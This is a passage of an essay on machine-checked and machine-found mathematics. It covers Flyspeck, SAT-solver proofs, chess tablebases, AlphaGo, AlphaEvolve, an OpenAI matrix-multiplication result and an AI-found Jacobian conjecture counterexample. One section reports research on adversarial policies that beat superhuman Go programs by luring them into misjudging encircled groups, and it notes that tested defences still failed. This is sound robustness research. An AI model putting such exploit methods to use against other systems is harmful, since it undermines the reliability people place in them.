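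Hales had by then decided to remove the doubt by machine. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, and it became a collaboration of more than 20 people that finished in August 2014. They used two proof assistants, Isabelle for the list of graphs and HOL Light for everything else. Yu and Jia put its size at about half a million lines of HOL Light code. The computing times were very uneven:

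| Part of the proof | Time to check |
|---|---|
| Written argument | About 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs (about 2 billion graphs examined) | A few hours |
| Linear inequalities | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | About 5,000 processor-hours |

In October 2014 Radboud University repeated the check of the nonlinear inequalities on its own machines. This took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

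Flyspeck verified the theorem by formalizing a rewritten proof rather than the one the referees had read, so Hales and colleagues do not claim that the 1998 text or its programs were free of errors. They corrected hundreds of small mistakes, and the original argument for one central estimate contained a more serious error. They also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. The bug had not affected the 1998 result, but it caused an early draft of the new version to miss two graphs. The referees were right about the theorem, but they checked only samples and could not have caught every error.

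Flyspeck's formal statement is short: for every packing there is a constant $c$ such that, for every radius $r \ge 1$, the number of centres within a distance $r$ of the origin is at most

$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

The second term allows for effects at the edge of the container and becomes negligible as $r$ grows. Hales and colleagues thought the most likely place for an error was the one statement they had translated by hand from Isabelle to HOL Light.

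### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Mathematicians designed the case analysis for both of those proofs, and a computer carried it out. For the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a program also chose the cases. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer to this problem, which is whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. If 3 and 4 are in the first group, for example, 5 has to go in the second.

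The positive integers cannot be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$). Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. A computer can check the split for 7,824 in a second. For 7,825 there are $2^{7825}$ possible splits, a number with more than 2,300 digits, and the proof has to exclude every one.

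Heule and colleagues gave each number $i$ a variable $x_i$, which is true if $i$ goes in the first group and false if it goes in the second. Each triple then yields two conditions, called clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \land (\neg x_3 \lor \neg x_4 \lor \neg x_5)$$

which say that at least one of the three is in the first group and at least one is not. The researchers then simplified the problem. A number that belongs to only one triple causes no trouble, because one can place it last, in whichever group breaks up the triple. Removing such triples again and again left 3,745 numbers. The two groups are also interchangeable, so it does no harm to put 2,520 in the first.

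Next, a program split the problem into a million cases, each of which assigned between 12 and 49 numbers to groups. It chose these numbers by trying an assignment and measuring how much else that assignment forced. It then split the cases into billions of smaller ones, and a SAT solver (a program for problems made of such clauses) showed that each was impossible. After Heule and colleagues tuned the splitting rules by hand, the work took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processors. They had estimated that it would take 300,000 processor-hours with the standard rules.

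The solver recorded its work as a DRAT proof, a long list of new clauses that ends with one that nothing can satisfy. For most clauses, the checker supposes that the clause is false and follows the immediate consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose the list already contains "a or b" and "a or not b", and the solver adds "a". If a were false, the first clause would make b true and the second would make it false, so the new clause is safe. The format also permits steps that do not follow from earlier clauses, such as the choice of a group for 2,520, if they leave at least one solution whenever there was one before. A separate check confirms that the million cases cover all the possibilities.

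This proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Reading it nonstop at 1,000 characters a minute would take more than 300,000 years. Heule and colleagues instead published a compressed 68-gigabyte description of the cases, from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. Checking therefore takes not much less computation than the original search, and the proof counts as checkable mainly because the checker is much simpler than the solver. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), another team reconstructed the proof and checked it with a formally verified program. This took 2,608 processor-days and a more detailed, 389-terabyte version of the proof.

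Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, such a proof is "a giant heap of random information". A reader does learn something from their analysis of the results, though. Once 2,520 is in the first group, 2,304 of the numbers up to 7,824 have only one possible place. The numbers 5,180 and 5,865 must both go in the first group, while 625 and 7,800 must both go in the second. But

$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2$$

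so 7,825 would complete a triple in either group. Anyone can follow this last step. Why those four numbers have to be where they are is buried in the computation. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists or whether a gigantic list of cases is the best there is. Larger proofs of this kind have followed, and Yu and Jia cite one of two petabytes, on a similar problem about sums.

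### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof had changed what mathematics is. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, the argument has these steps:

1. Proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalizable (one could in principle write them out in a formal language).
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalizable, but nobody can survey it.
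3. A computer run fills the gap, and confidence in computers rests on "a complex set of empirical factors".
4. So people know the theorem partly by experiment, and accepting it as proved changes the meaning of "proof".

Tymoczko concluded that some mathematical knowledge is a posteriori, meaning that its justification depends on experience, and that theorems do not have a kind of certainty that natural science cannot reach. Duede and Davey point out that the third step relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. People learn this from experience with computers, as they learn to trust a thermometer.

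Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if Teller cannot follow it, and so is a computer's. Surveyability affects whether people can tell that they have a proof. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends a similar view and adds that surveyability and formalizability often conflict, which is plausible for a proof that runs to terabytes. Teller's reply preserves the old concept of proof, but it doesn't show that anyone knows the four-colour theorem independently of experience, because a proof that nobody can check doesn't give anyone knowledge.

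In 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the four-colour proof has an empirical element but denied that this was new. Someone who works out a long sum on paper has to believe that they made no mistakes and read the result correctly. These are empirical beliefs about marks on paper and the person's own reliability. If Detlefsen and Luker are right, the computer only made an old dependence on such beliefs more visible. Schmidt's 15 corrections to the hand-checked pages are good evidence for their view.

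In 1998, Tyler Burge challenged the premise about reliable programs. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may use a lemma they remember proving that morning, without first testing their memory and arguing from its success rate. Burge thinks they are entitled to rely on memory unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that the reasoning they remember justifies the theorem. He thinks Appel and Haken's program deserves the same treatment. It carried out steps that they had designed and understood, so their reasoning depended on its reliability but didn't use that reliability as a premise. Their knowledge could still be a priori (independent of experience), although discovering that the machine was faulty would have undermined it.

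Burge contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. The genius's record might be a good reason to believe them, but only in the way that a weather forecaster's record is. A restricted AI that announces theorems is in the same position. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that sorts graphs by whether four colours are enough, has never been wrong, and approves every graph on Appel and Haken's list. (They simplify, since the real program tested reducibility.) Nobody knows what method the network uses, so on Burge's account its verdict does not give a priori knowledge. But if the system outputs a proof, and a checker that people understand confirms it, Duede and Davey argue that people do gain such knowledge, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

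Their argument depends on treating the checker as a mechanical version of a human proof-reader. Lean's kernel fits that description fairly well. Discovering faults like those of July 2026 would suspend the entitlement until someone had fixed the kernel and checked the proof again.

### Which steps formal verification weakens

Tymoczko wrote that the four-colour proof was formalizable before anyone had formalized it. Gonthier later did so, and Flyspeck did the same for the proof of Kepler's conjecture. In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) points out that anything proved in a proof assistant is automatically formalizable. He adds that some formal proofs are also surveyable, since the languages of Mizar and Isabelle are designed to be legible, and that getting a proof accepted by a machine is usually harder than convincing a knowledgeable mathematician.

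Formal verification most weakens the step about empirical confidence. In 1976 a sceptic had to trust programs that a few people had written for a single theorem. Oscar Lanford, who proved a different theorem by computer, held that anyone who does this must prove the program correct and understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system shares out time. Flyspeck removed much of that burden. Its HOL Light calculations never used the processor's built-in decimal arithmetic, because every sum was proved as a small theorem. The team also replayed the main argument in a second proof assistant, HOL Zero. But some dependence on experience remains. When sceptics asked why they should trust Coq, Gonthier answered that it was reasonable to say its code "has been verified experimentally", by many users on different machines over 20 years.

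These proofs are still too long for anyone to survey, and formalization tends to make them longer. Gonthier's script is far longer than the paper it started from, and the verified check of the triples proof needed twice as much data. But a person now has less to survey before relying on the result. For Kepler's conjecture, they need to survey the formal statement with its definitions, the kernel and one hand translation. For the triples problem, the material to survey includes the 19-line program that turned the question into clauses.

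No amount of checking can settle whether people know these theorems a priori. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem established by a long computation is known only a posteriori, and his reasons apply equally to a computation inside a proof assistant. But Prawitz treated certainty as a separate question, and he thought a computer's report could deserve more trust than a mathematician's. Flyspeck supports his view, since Hales and colleagues rate a HOL Light proof as more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has only been through peer review.

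## Game moves and algorithms found by machine

People also call machine outputs "verified" when no proof assistant has checked them, and they mean different things by the word. An exhaustive computation supports a chess endgame database, while only results support the most famous move in computer Go. Anyone with school algebra and patience can confirm a machine-made algorithm for multiplying matrices.

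### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase lists every chess position with a given set of pieces, along with its result under perfect play and usually the number of moves needed. Programs build it backwards from checkmate, a method called retrograde analysis. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, credits its modern form to a 1965 article by the mathematician Richard Bellman. To find White's wins, a program goes through these steps:

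1. List every legal placement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position from which White can move to a marked one.
4. Mark every position in which Black has a legal move and all of Black's legal moves lead to marked ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new positions turn up. White cannot force a win from any position that is still unmarked.

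For example, a black king on a8 is in checkmate if White has a king on b6 and a rook on c8. Moving the rook back to c7 gives a position where White mates in one. If Black's king is on b8 instead, its only legal move is to a8, so step 4 marks that position too. Moving White's king back from b6 to c6 then gives a mate in two.

A finished table can be checked without any knowledge of the program that built it. Write $D(p)$ for the number of single moves, by either side, from position $p$ to mate. It is 0 at checkmate, and everywhere else in White's wins

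$$D(p) = \begin{cases} 1 + \min_q D(q) & \text{if White is to move} \\ 1 + \max_q D(q) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ runs over the positions one legal move away. If every entry obeys this rule, White wins by following the table, because $D$ falls with every move and must reach 0. But the checker needs the whole table. A printed line of 200 perfect moves proves very little, since Black could have answered differently at any point. The evidence for a tablebase win is therefore close to exhaustive recomputation, a grade below a short certificate.

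In 1977 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, took a table of moves for the chess ending of queen against rook to a computer chess championship in Toronto. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win for the queen. Strong players who took the queen's side could not win against the table's moves, which often separated the rook from its king, contrary to the usual advice. Thompson then challenged Walter Browne, the United States champion, to win within 50 moves from a position that could be won in 31 using the table. Browne failed at his first attempt, but after studying the ending he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move. The chess site ChessBase (2022) dates the challenge to 1978.

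Lewis Stiller extended the method to six pieces in 1991, on a computer that had just enough memory for the 7.7 billion positions. Experts had argued for decades about whether rook and bishop could beat two knights. The Latvian player Friedrich Amelung thought the knights had no defence, but Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote in 1940 that this seemed untrue. The tables supported Amelung, with White winning about 95 percent of positions. In the longest win Stiller found, with rook and knight against two knights, White needs 243 moves to force a capture that leaves a simpler won ending.

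The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé called the moves in these endings "beyond comprehension" and thought a grandmaster would play the endings no better than a beginner. The moves lie outside what the computer scientist Donald Michie called the "human window", the range of methods that people can follow.

Records depend on what one counts. Thompson and Peter Karrer found in 2000 that mate itself takes 262 moves from Stiller's position, although ChessBase credits that figure to Stiller. Later records count either to mate or to conversion, meaning a capture, a promotion or mate:

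| Pieces | Ending | Longest known win |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two knights against pawn | 115 moves to mate |
| 6 | Rook and knight against two knights | 262 moves to mate |
| 7 | Queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 moves to conversion |
| 7 | Queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight | 549 moves to mate |
| 8 | Endings without pawns | 584 moves to conversion |

The 549-move win starts with six moves that turn the pawn into a knight, and the hard part comes afterwards. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who found the eight-piece record, prefers to count moves to conversion because preliminary moves like these can inflate a count to mate.

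Bourzutschky had solved the eight-piece endings without pawns, and those with one blocked pair of pawns, by the time he paused the work in 2022. A second article by ChessBase (2022) describes some of the results. In a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship, Black had a forced mate in 370 moves, and only one move kept the win. A strong chess program with access to six-piece tables chose that move, but rated Black's position as only slightly better. In another position, White needs 273 moves to reach a clearly winning ending. White's king travels around the pawns to h6 and down to f2, which it reaches on move 129, and then returns by the same route.

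Some tablebase results, however, are easy to understand once seen. One composer had published a puzzle that ended in a draw, with Black capturing a queen and giving stalemate. Bourzutschky's tables showed that Black wins by not capturing the queen.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, which means it placed a stone diagonally above an opposing one. Professionals had learned to avoid this move because it concedes too much territory along the side. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, and Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said "It's not a human move" and called it beautiful.

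Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo chose its moves. A policy network, trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, predicted the next move. A value network, trained on games that AlphaGo had played against itself, estimated each side's chance of winning. AlphaGo then explored possible continuations many thousands of times, at each position following the move $a$ with the highest value of

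$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average estimated value of what followed $a$ so far, $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$, $N$ is the total number of tries from that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves a person might play, but shrinks for each move as the search tries it more often. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

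The policy network is a human model in the sense used here. David Silver, who led the project, said the network had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. This figure measures how unusual the move would be for a person, not how good it was. AlphaGo played the move because further search kept returning high values for it despite its low starting probability.

The value network's estimates can be badly wrong. In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move, the 78th, and on the next move the network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent. The estimate collapsed only around move 87, and AlphaGo lost. A certificate for move 37 would have to contain a winning answer to every reply, as a tablebase does, but Go has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions. The only evidence for move 37 is AlphaGo's record and the estimates of later programs.

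AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games and beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. This restricted AI had even less information about people than the earlier version, and its moves were no easier to certify.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A Go program's record against people and other programs poorly predicted how it would do against an opponent that looks for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker could query KataGo's network while searching for moves, and it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

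The attacking program beat KataGo without playing Go well. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not treat the ring as endangered until it was too late to save it, though a decent amateur would have noticed. The same trick worked against other strong programs that the attacker had never played. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attack from the games and used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked program on a public server. People could therefore understand the attack, even though KataGo's ordinary play is often hard to understand.

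Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tested some obvious remedies in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The defended programs could cope with the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still found ways to beat them:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions that contain the trick | 91 percent |
| Several rounds of training against new attackers | 81 percent |
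| A different type of neural network | 78 percent |

Most of the successful new attacks again involved rings of stones. The attacks show that a program can win almost all its ordinary games and still misjudge a type of position that people understand, though they do not show that move 37 was bad. Building a reliable system should be easy in Go, which has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games. If developers cannot remove a known weakness in Go, a good record in a less clearly defined domain deserves even less confidence.

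### What Go players learned

Professionals nevertheless changed how they play. Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program preferred. They rated a decision as better when the gap between the two was smaller.

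By this measure, the quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also departed from previously recorded sequences more often, and their new moves were more strongly associated with good decisions than earlier new moves had been. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

One weakness is that the scores came from a program of the same general kind, so they partly measure agreement with programs. A player who memorised a program's openings would also score better without understanding them. Still, players could learn from more than a list of winning moves, because free programs that appeared after AlphaGo let them try any alternative and see how the estimate changed. Researchers have since taught grandmasters chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

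### Checking a multiplication scheme

An algorithm can have a much better certificate than a Go move. Multiplying two $2 \times 2$ matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of the seven products are

$$M_3 = a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}), \qquad M_5 = (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

and the scheme obtains the top right entry of the answer by adding them:

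$$\begin{aligned} M_3 + M_5 &= a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22} \\ &= a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22} \end{aligned}$$

This is what the definition of matrix multiplication requires. Expanding the other three entries in the same way proves the scheme correct for all numbers. A computer does this by checking 64 coefficients, one for each combination of an entry of $A$, an entry of $B$ and an entry of the answer. Eight must be 1 and the other 56 must be 0.

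The entries can themselves be matrices, so the scheme applies to larger problems by repeatedly cutting each matrix into four blocks. Each time the size doubles, the work grows about sevenfold instead of eightfold, so multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.81}$ steps. The expansion confirms that terms cancel, but a reader may still wonder how anyone would think of those seven products.

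### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for matrix multiplication schemes as a game in which each move adds one product and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. For $4 \times 4$ matrices it found a scheme with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method used twice, though the scheme works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The output was a list of coefficients that was easy to check but hard to learn from.

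AlphaDev (2023) searched for short sequences of machine instructions that sort a few numbers. People can test such a routine on every possible order of its inputs. They could also see why one improvement worked. The old code took the smallest of three numbers, but an earlier step had already put two of them in order, so comparing two numbers was enough. Developers added the routines to a standard C++ library.

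FunSearch (2023) searched for programs that construct answers, rather than for the answers themselves. A language model wrote variations on the best programs so far, and an automatic evaluator ran and scored them. One target was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with three values per coordinate such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch's program built a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. A checker takes each of the 130,816 pairs of points and confirms that the third point on their line is not in the set.

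Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), who built FunSearch, argued that a short program is worth more than the raw list of points because it describes how to construct the solution. In a related problem, they noticed an unexpected symmetry in the code FunSearch had written, restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, and found better ones. Learning this from a bare list would have been much harder. Unlike AlphaTensor, however, FunSearch got its programs from a language model trained on human writing, so its success doesn't show that a restricted AI would write readable code.

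AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, applies the same approach to longer programs. It found a way to multiply $4 \times 4$ matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method needs 49. A checker can confirm this by comparing 4,096 coefficients. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. No identity proves that rule correct, so Google tested it in simulation and measured it in use. Its developers said they chose it over a neural network partly because the code is easy to read and debug.

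Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to study how fast the number of operations in matrix multiplication grows as the matrices get larger, according to the references in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026). But the decisive results came from an internal OpenAI model.

### The exponent 9/4

The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two large $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, where $\omega$ is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Strassen's scheme shows that $\omega$ is at most 2.81. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Half a century of work had brought the upper bound down to 2.371177. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October 2026, and in November proved that no algorithm can do better. Doubling the size of large matrices therefore multiplies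 the minimum number of operations by about 4.76.

People now understand the upper bound fairly well. The original 13-page argument combined familiar tools, including Strassen's theory for comparing such problems, with a new way to separate calculations that share an input. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the argument did not construct an algorithm for any particular size of matrix.

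Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned it into an explicit recipe. The idea is to do several polynomial multiplications for the price of fewer. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial $A(z)$ by each of $P_1, \ldots, P_{c+1}$. We can instead multiply $A$ by the $c$ differences $P_j - zP_{j+1}$. When we shift the results and add them, everything in the middle cancels:

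$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} z^{j-1}A\,(P_j - zP_{j+1}) = AP_1 - z^c AP_{c+1}$$

If $c$ is large enough, the two products on the right use different powers of $z$, so we can read off $AP_1$ and then work out the others one at a time. This gives $c+1$ products from $c$ multiplications, but it doesn't yet save any work, because the polynomials we multiply have become slightly longer. However, the powers between $AP_1$ and $z^cAP_{c+1}$ are unused, and Pass generalises an OpenAI construction that fits part of another product into this gap. Then $c$ multiplications give $c+2$ useful results, which more than makes up for the extra length.

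By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass obtains schemes like Strassen's with exponents as close as desired to

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

With $c = 10$ this is about 2.367, which is below the old record, and with $c = 100$ it is about 2.261. For very large $c$ the two logarithms are close to $3/c$ and $2/c$, so the expression approaches $3/2 \times 3/2 = 9/4$. The algorithm is useless in practice because the constants hidden in its running time are enormous.

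Other researchers explained the bound in different ways. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an algorithm, while *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) reaches the result through a quantity that specialists have used since 1990. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends the proof from complex numbers to every field (every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). It works through a small case by hand, which gives an exponent below 2.695, and proves that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give a bound below 9/4.

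That last result did not rule out a faster algorithm built from other ingredients. It relied on a function that assigns sizes to matrix multiplication problems, and Amanov and colleagues observed that if a genuine invariant took the same values, $\omega$ would be exactly 9/4. So a month before OpenAI released the lower bound, people who had studied the upper bound closely could already see one way it might be the true value of $\omega$.

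The lower bound is much less settled. Maier (2026) outlines its 111-page proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Repeated use of an algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could shrink certain networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. A separate argument shows that those networks cannot become that small, so no such algorithm exists. The paper also proves that multiplying $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. Earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of $n^2$, such as $2.5n^2$, which is lower than the new bound once $n$ exceeds 625.

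OpenAI formalized the exponent result in Lean. The formal statement covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that a fresh rebuild of the proof's 592 modules passed both Lean's own checker and nanoda.

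The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had doubted that $\omega$ was 2 but had not expected anyone to prove a lower bound above 2 soon. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that it "might take us years" to understand the recent AI solutions. He now assumes that a proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. When a result has no formal proof, that assumption rests on the company's track record. Maier notes that in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalized papers in algebraic geometry because of a sign error.

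*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University called the lower-bound paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". Zamir and Ryan Williams of MIT nevertheless noticed that one step, the limit on networks that test for repeated items, also gave the first lower bound of its kind for Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates that theorists use to study computation. It shows that the number of gates has to grow faster than the length of the list, which researchers had been trying to prove for such problems since the 1970s. The paper did not highlight this consequence, and according to Zamir nobody yet understands how the model arrived at it.

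## What understanding adds to a checked result

Lean's kernel has accepted OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, but mathematicians still want to know how the proof works. The American geometer William Thurston described the same wish in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the quarrel over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that the table isn't what they wanted.

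Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes up Thurston's point and argues that a theory of understanding should be a theory of abilities. If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis and someone asks what that means, the teacher will list what the student can do. For a single result, understanding means being able to do these things, beyond knowing that the result is true:

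- explain why it holds and what each part of the argument is for
- rebuild it from a few main ideas, without the text
- vary it, by changing an assumption and working out what follows
- transfer its ideas to a different problem

One of Avigad's examples goes back to Diophantus. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are both sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². School algebra proves that this always happens:

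$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2$$

Anyone can check the identity $(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2$ by multiplying it out, but it looks like a trick. A second proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers and $i^2 = -1$. The norm of $a+bi$ is $(a+bi)(a-bi) = a^2+b^2$, and the norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. A reader who understands this can replace $i$ with $\sqrt{-2}$ and find that the product of two numbers of the form $a^2 + 2b^2$ also has that form. For example, $3 = 1^2 + 2 \times 1^2$ and $11 = 3^2 + 2 \times 1^2$, and their product is $33 = 1^2 + 2 \times 4^2$.

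A person does not gain these abilities from a proof assistant's verdict or from following every line. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people also want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order and not another. The second proof also tends to produce an "aha" moment, which Avigad takes as a sign that there is something to explain. But a person can have this feeling and still fail to do anything with the proof.

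### Three points with one image

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns the same number of them, each calculated by a polynomial. One example is $(x, y) \mapsto (x, y + x^2)$, whose inverse is $(x, y) \mapsto (x, y - x^2)$. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volumes near a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends different nearby points to different places. For polynomials over the complex numbers, a determinant that is never zero must be constant. The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse. It goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939.

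On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable:

$$\begin{aligned} F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

At the point (0, 0, −1/4) every term that contains $x$ or $y$ vanishes, so the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal −1/2, and

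$$\begin{aligned} F_1 &= -\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac{9}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14 \\ F_2 &= -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0 \\ F_3 &= 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0 \end{aligned}$$

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) has the same image, so the map has no inverse. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed all of this in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July. By adding variables that the map leaves unchanged, they also proved that the conjecture fails in every higher dimension. The conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension and still open in two.

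So within about a day, people knew that the conjecture was false as securely as they know anything in mathematics, but they had no idea why the map worked. Terence Tao's post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, shows how strange the map looked. Its polynomials have degree at most 7, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term (Tao's post has 1,299, a slip), and in this determinant they are all zero. Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust. A tighter count, using the components' actual degrees of 7, 6 and 4, still gives 679 equations for 239 coefficients. Tao concluded that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

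Claude Fable is a general model, but a restricted AI could have produced the same output. The three formulas and three points are a complete refutation, and nothing in them is addressed to a reader.

### Tao's digestion

Digestion is the work of turning a correct but opaque result into one that people understand. Others had begun this work before Tao. On 20 July Andy Jiang posted a geometric reading of the map, itself found with AI. Tao wanted a version that used little algebraic geometry and as few miracles as possible.

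He started from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one:

$$L = as + bt, \qquad Q = cs^2 + dst + et^2$$

$$LQ = ac\,s^3 + (ad+bc)\,s^2t + (ae+bd)\,st^2 + be\,t^3$$

A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$. Any of the three can serve as $L$, so there are three ways to split the cubic into a linear and a quadratic part. Multiplication is therefore three-to-one, as a counterexample requires.

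The same product also arises in a less interesting way, by doubling $L$ and halving $Q$, for example. Tao removed this freedom with the resultant,

$$\mathrm{Res}(L,Q) = a^2e - abd + b^2c,$$

which is zero exactly when $L$ and $Q$ have a root in common. Multiplying $L$ by $\lambda$ and dividing $Q$ by $\lambda$ multiplies the resultant by $\lambda$. If we require the resultant to be 1, only one scaling is left for each of the three splittings.

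The same requirement makes the map invertible near any point. Since the resultant isn't zero, the root of $L$ always differs from the roots of $Q$. When the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and we can still tell which one came from $L$. Far from the starting point we may no longer be able to tell, which is how a map can be locally invertible everywhere and still have no global inverse.

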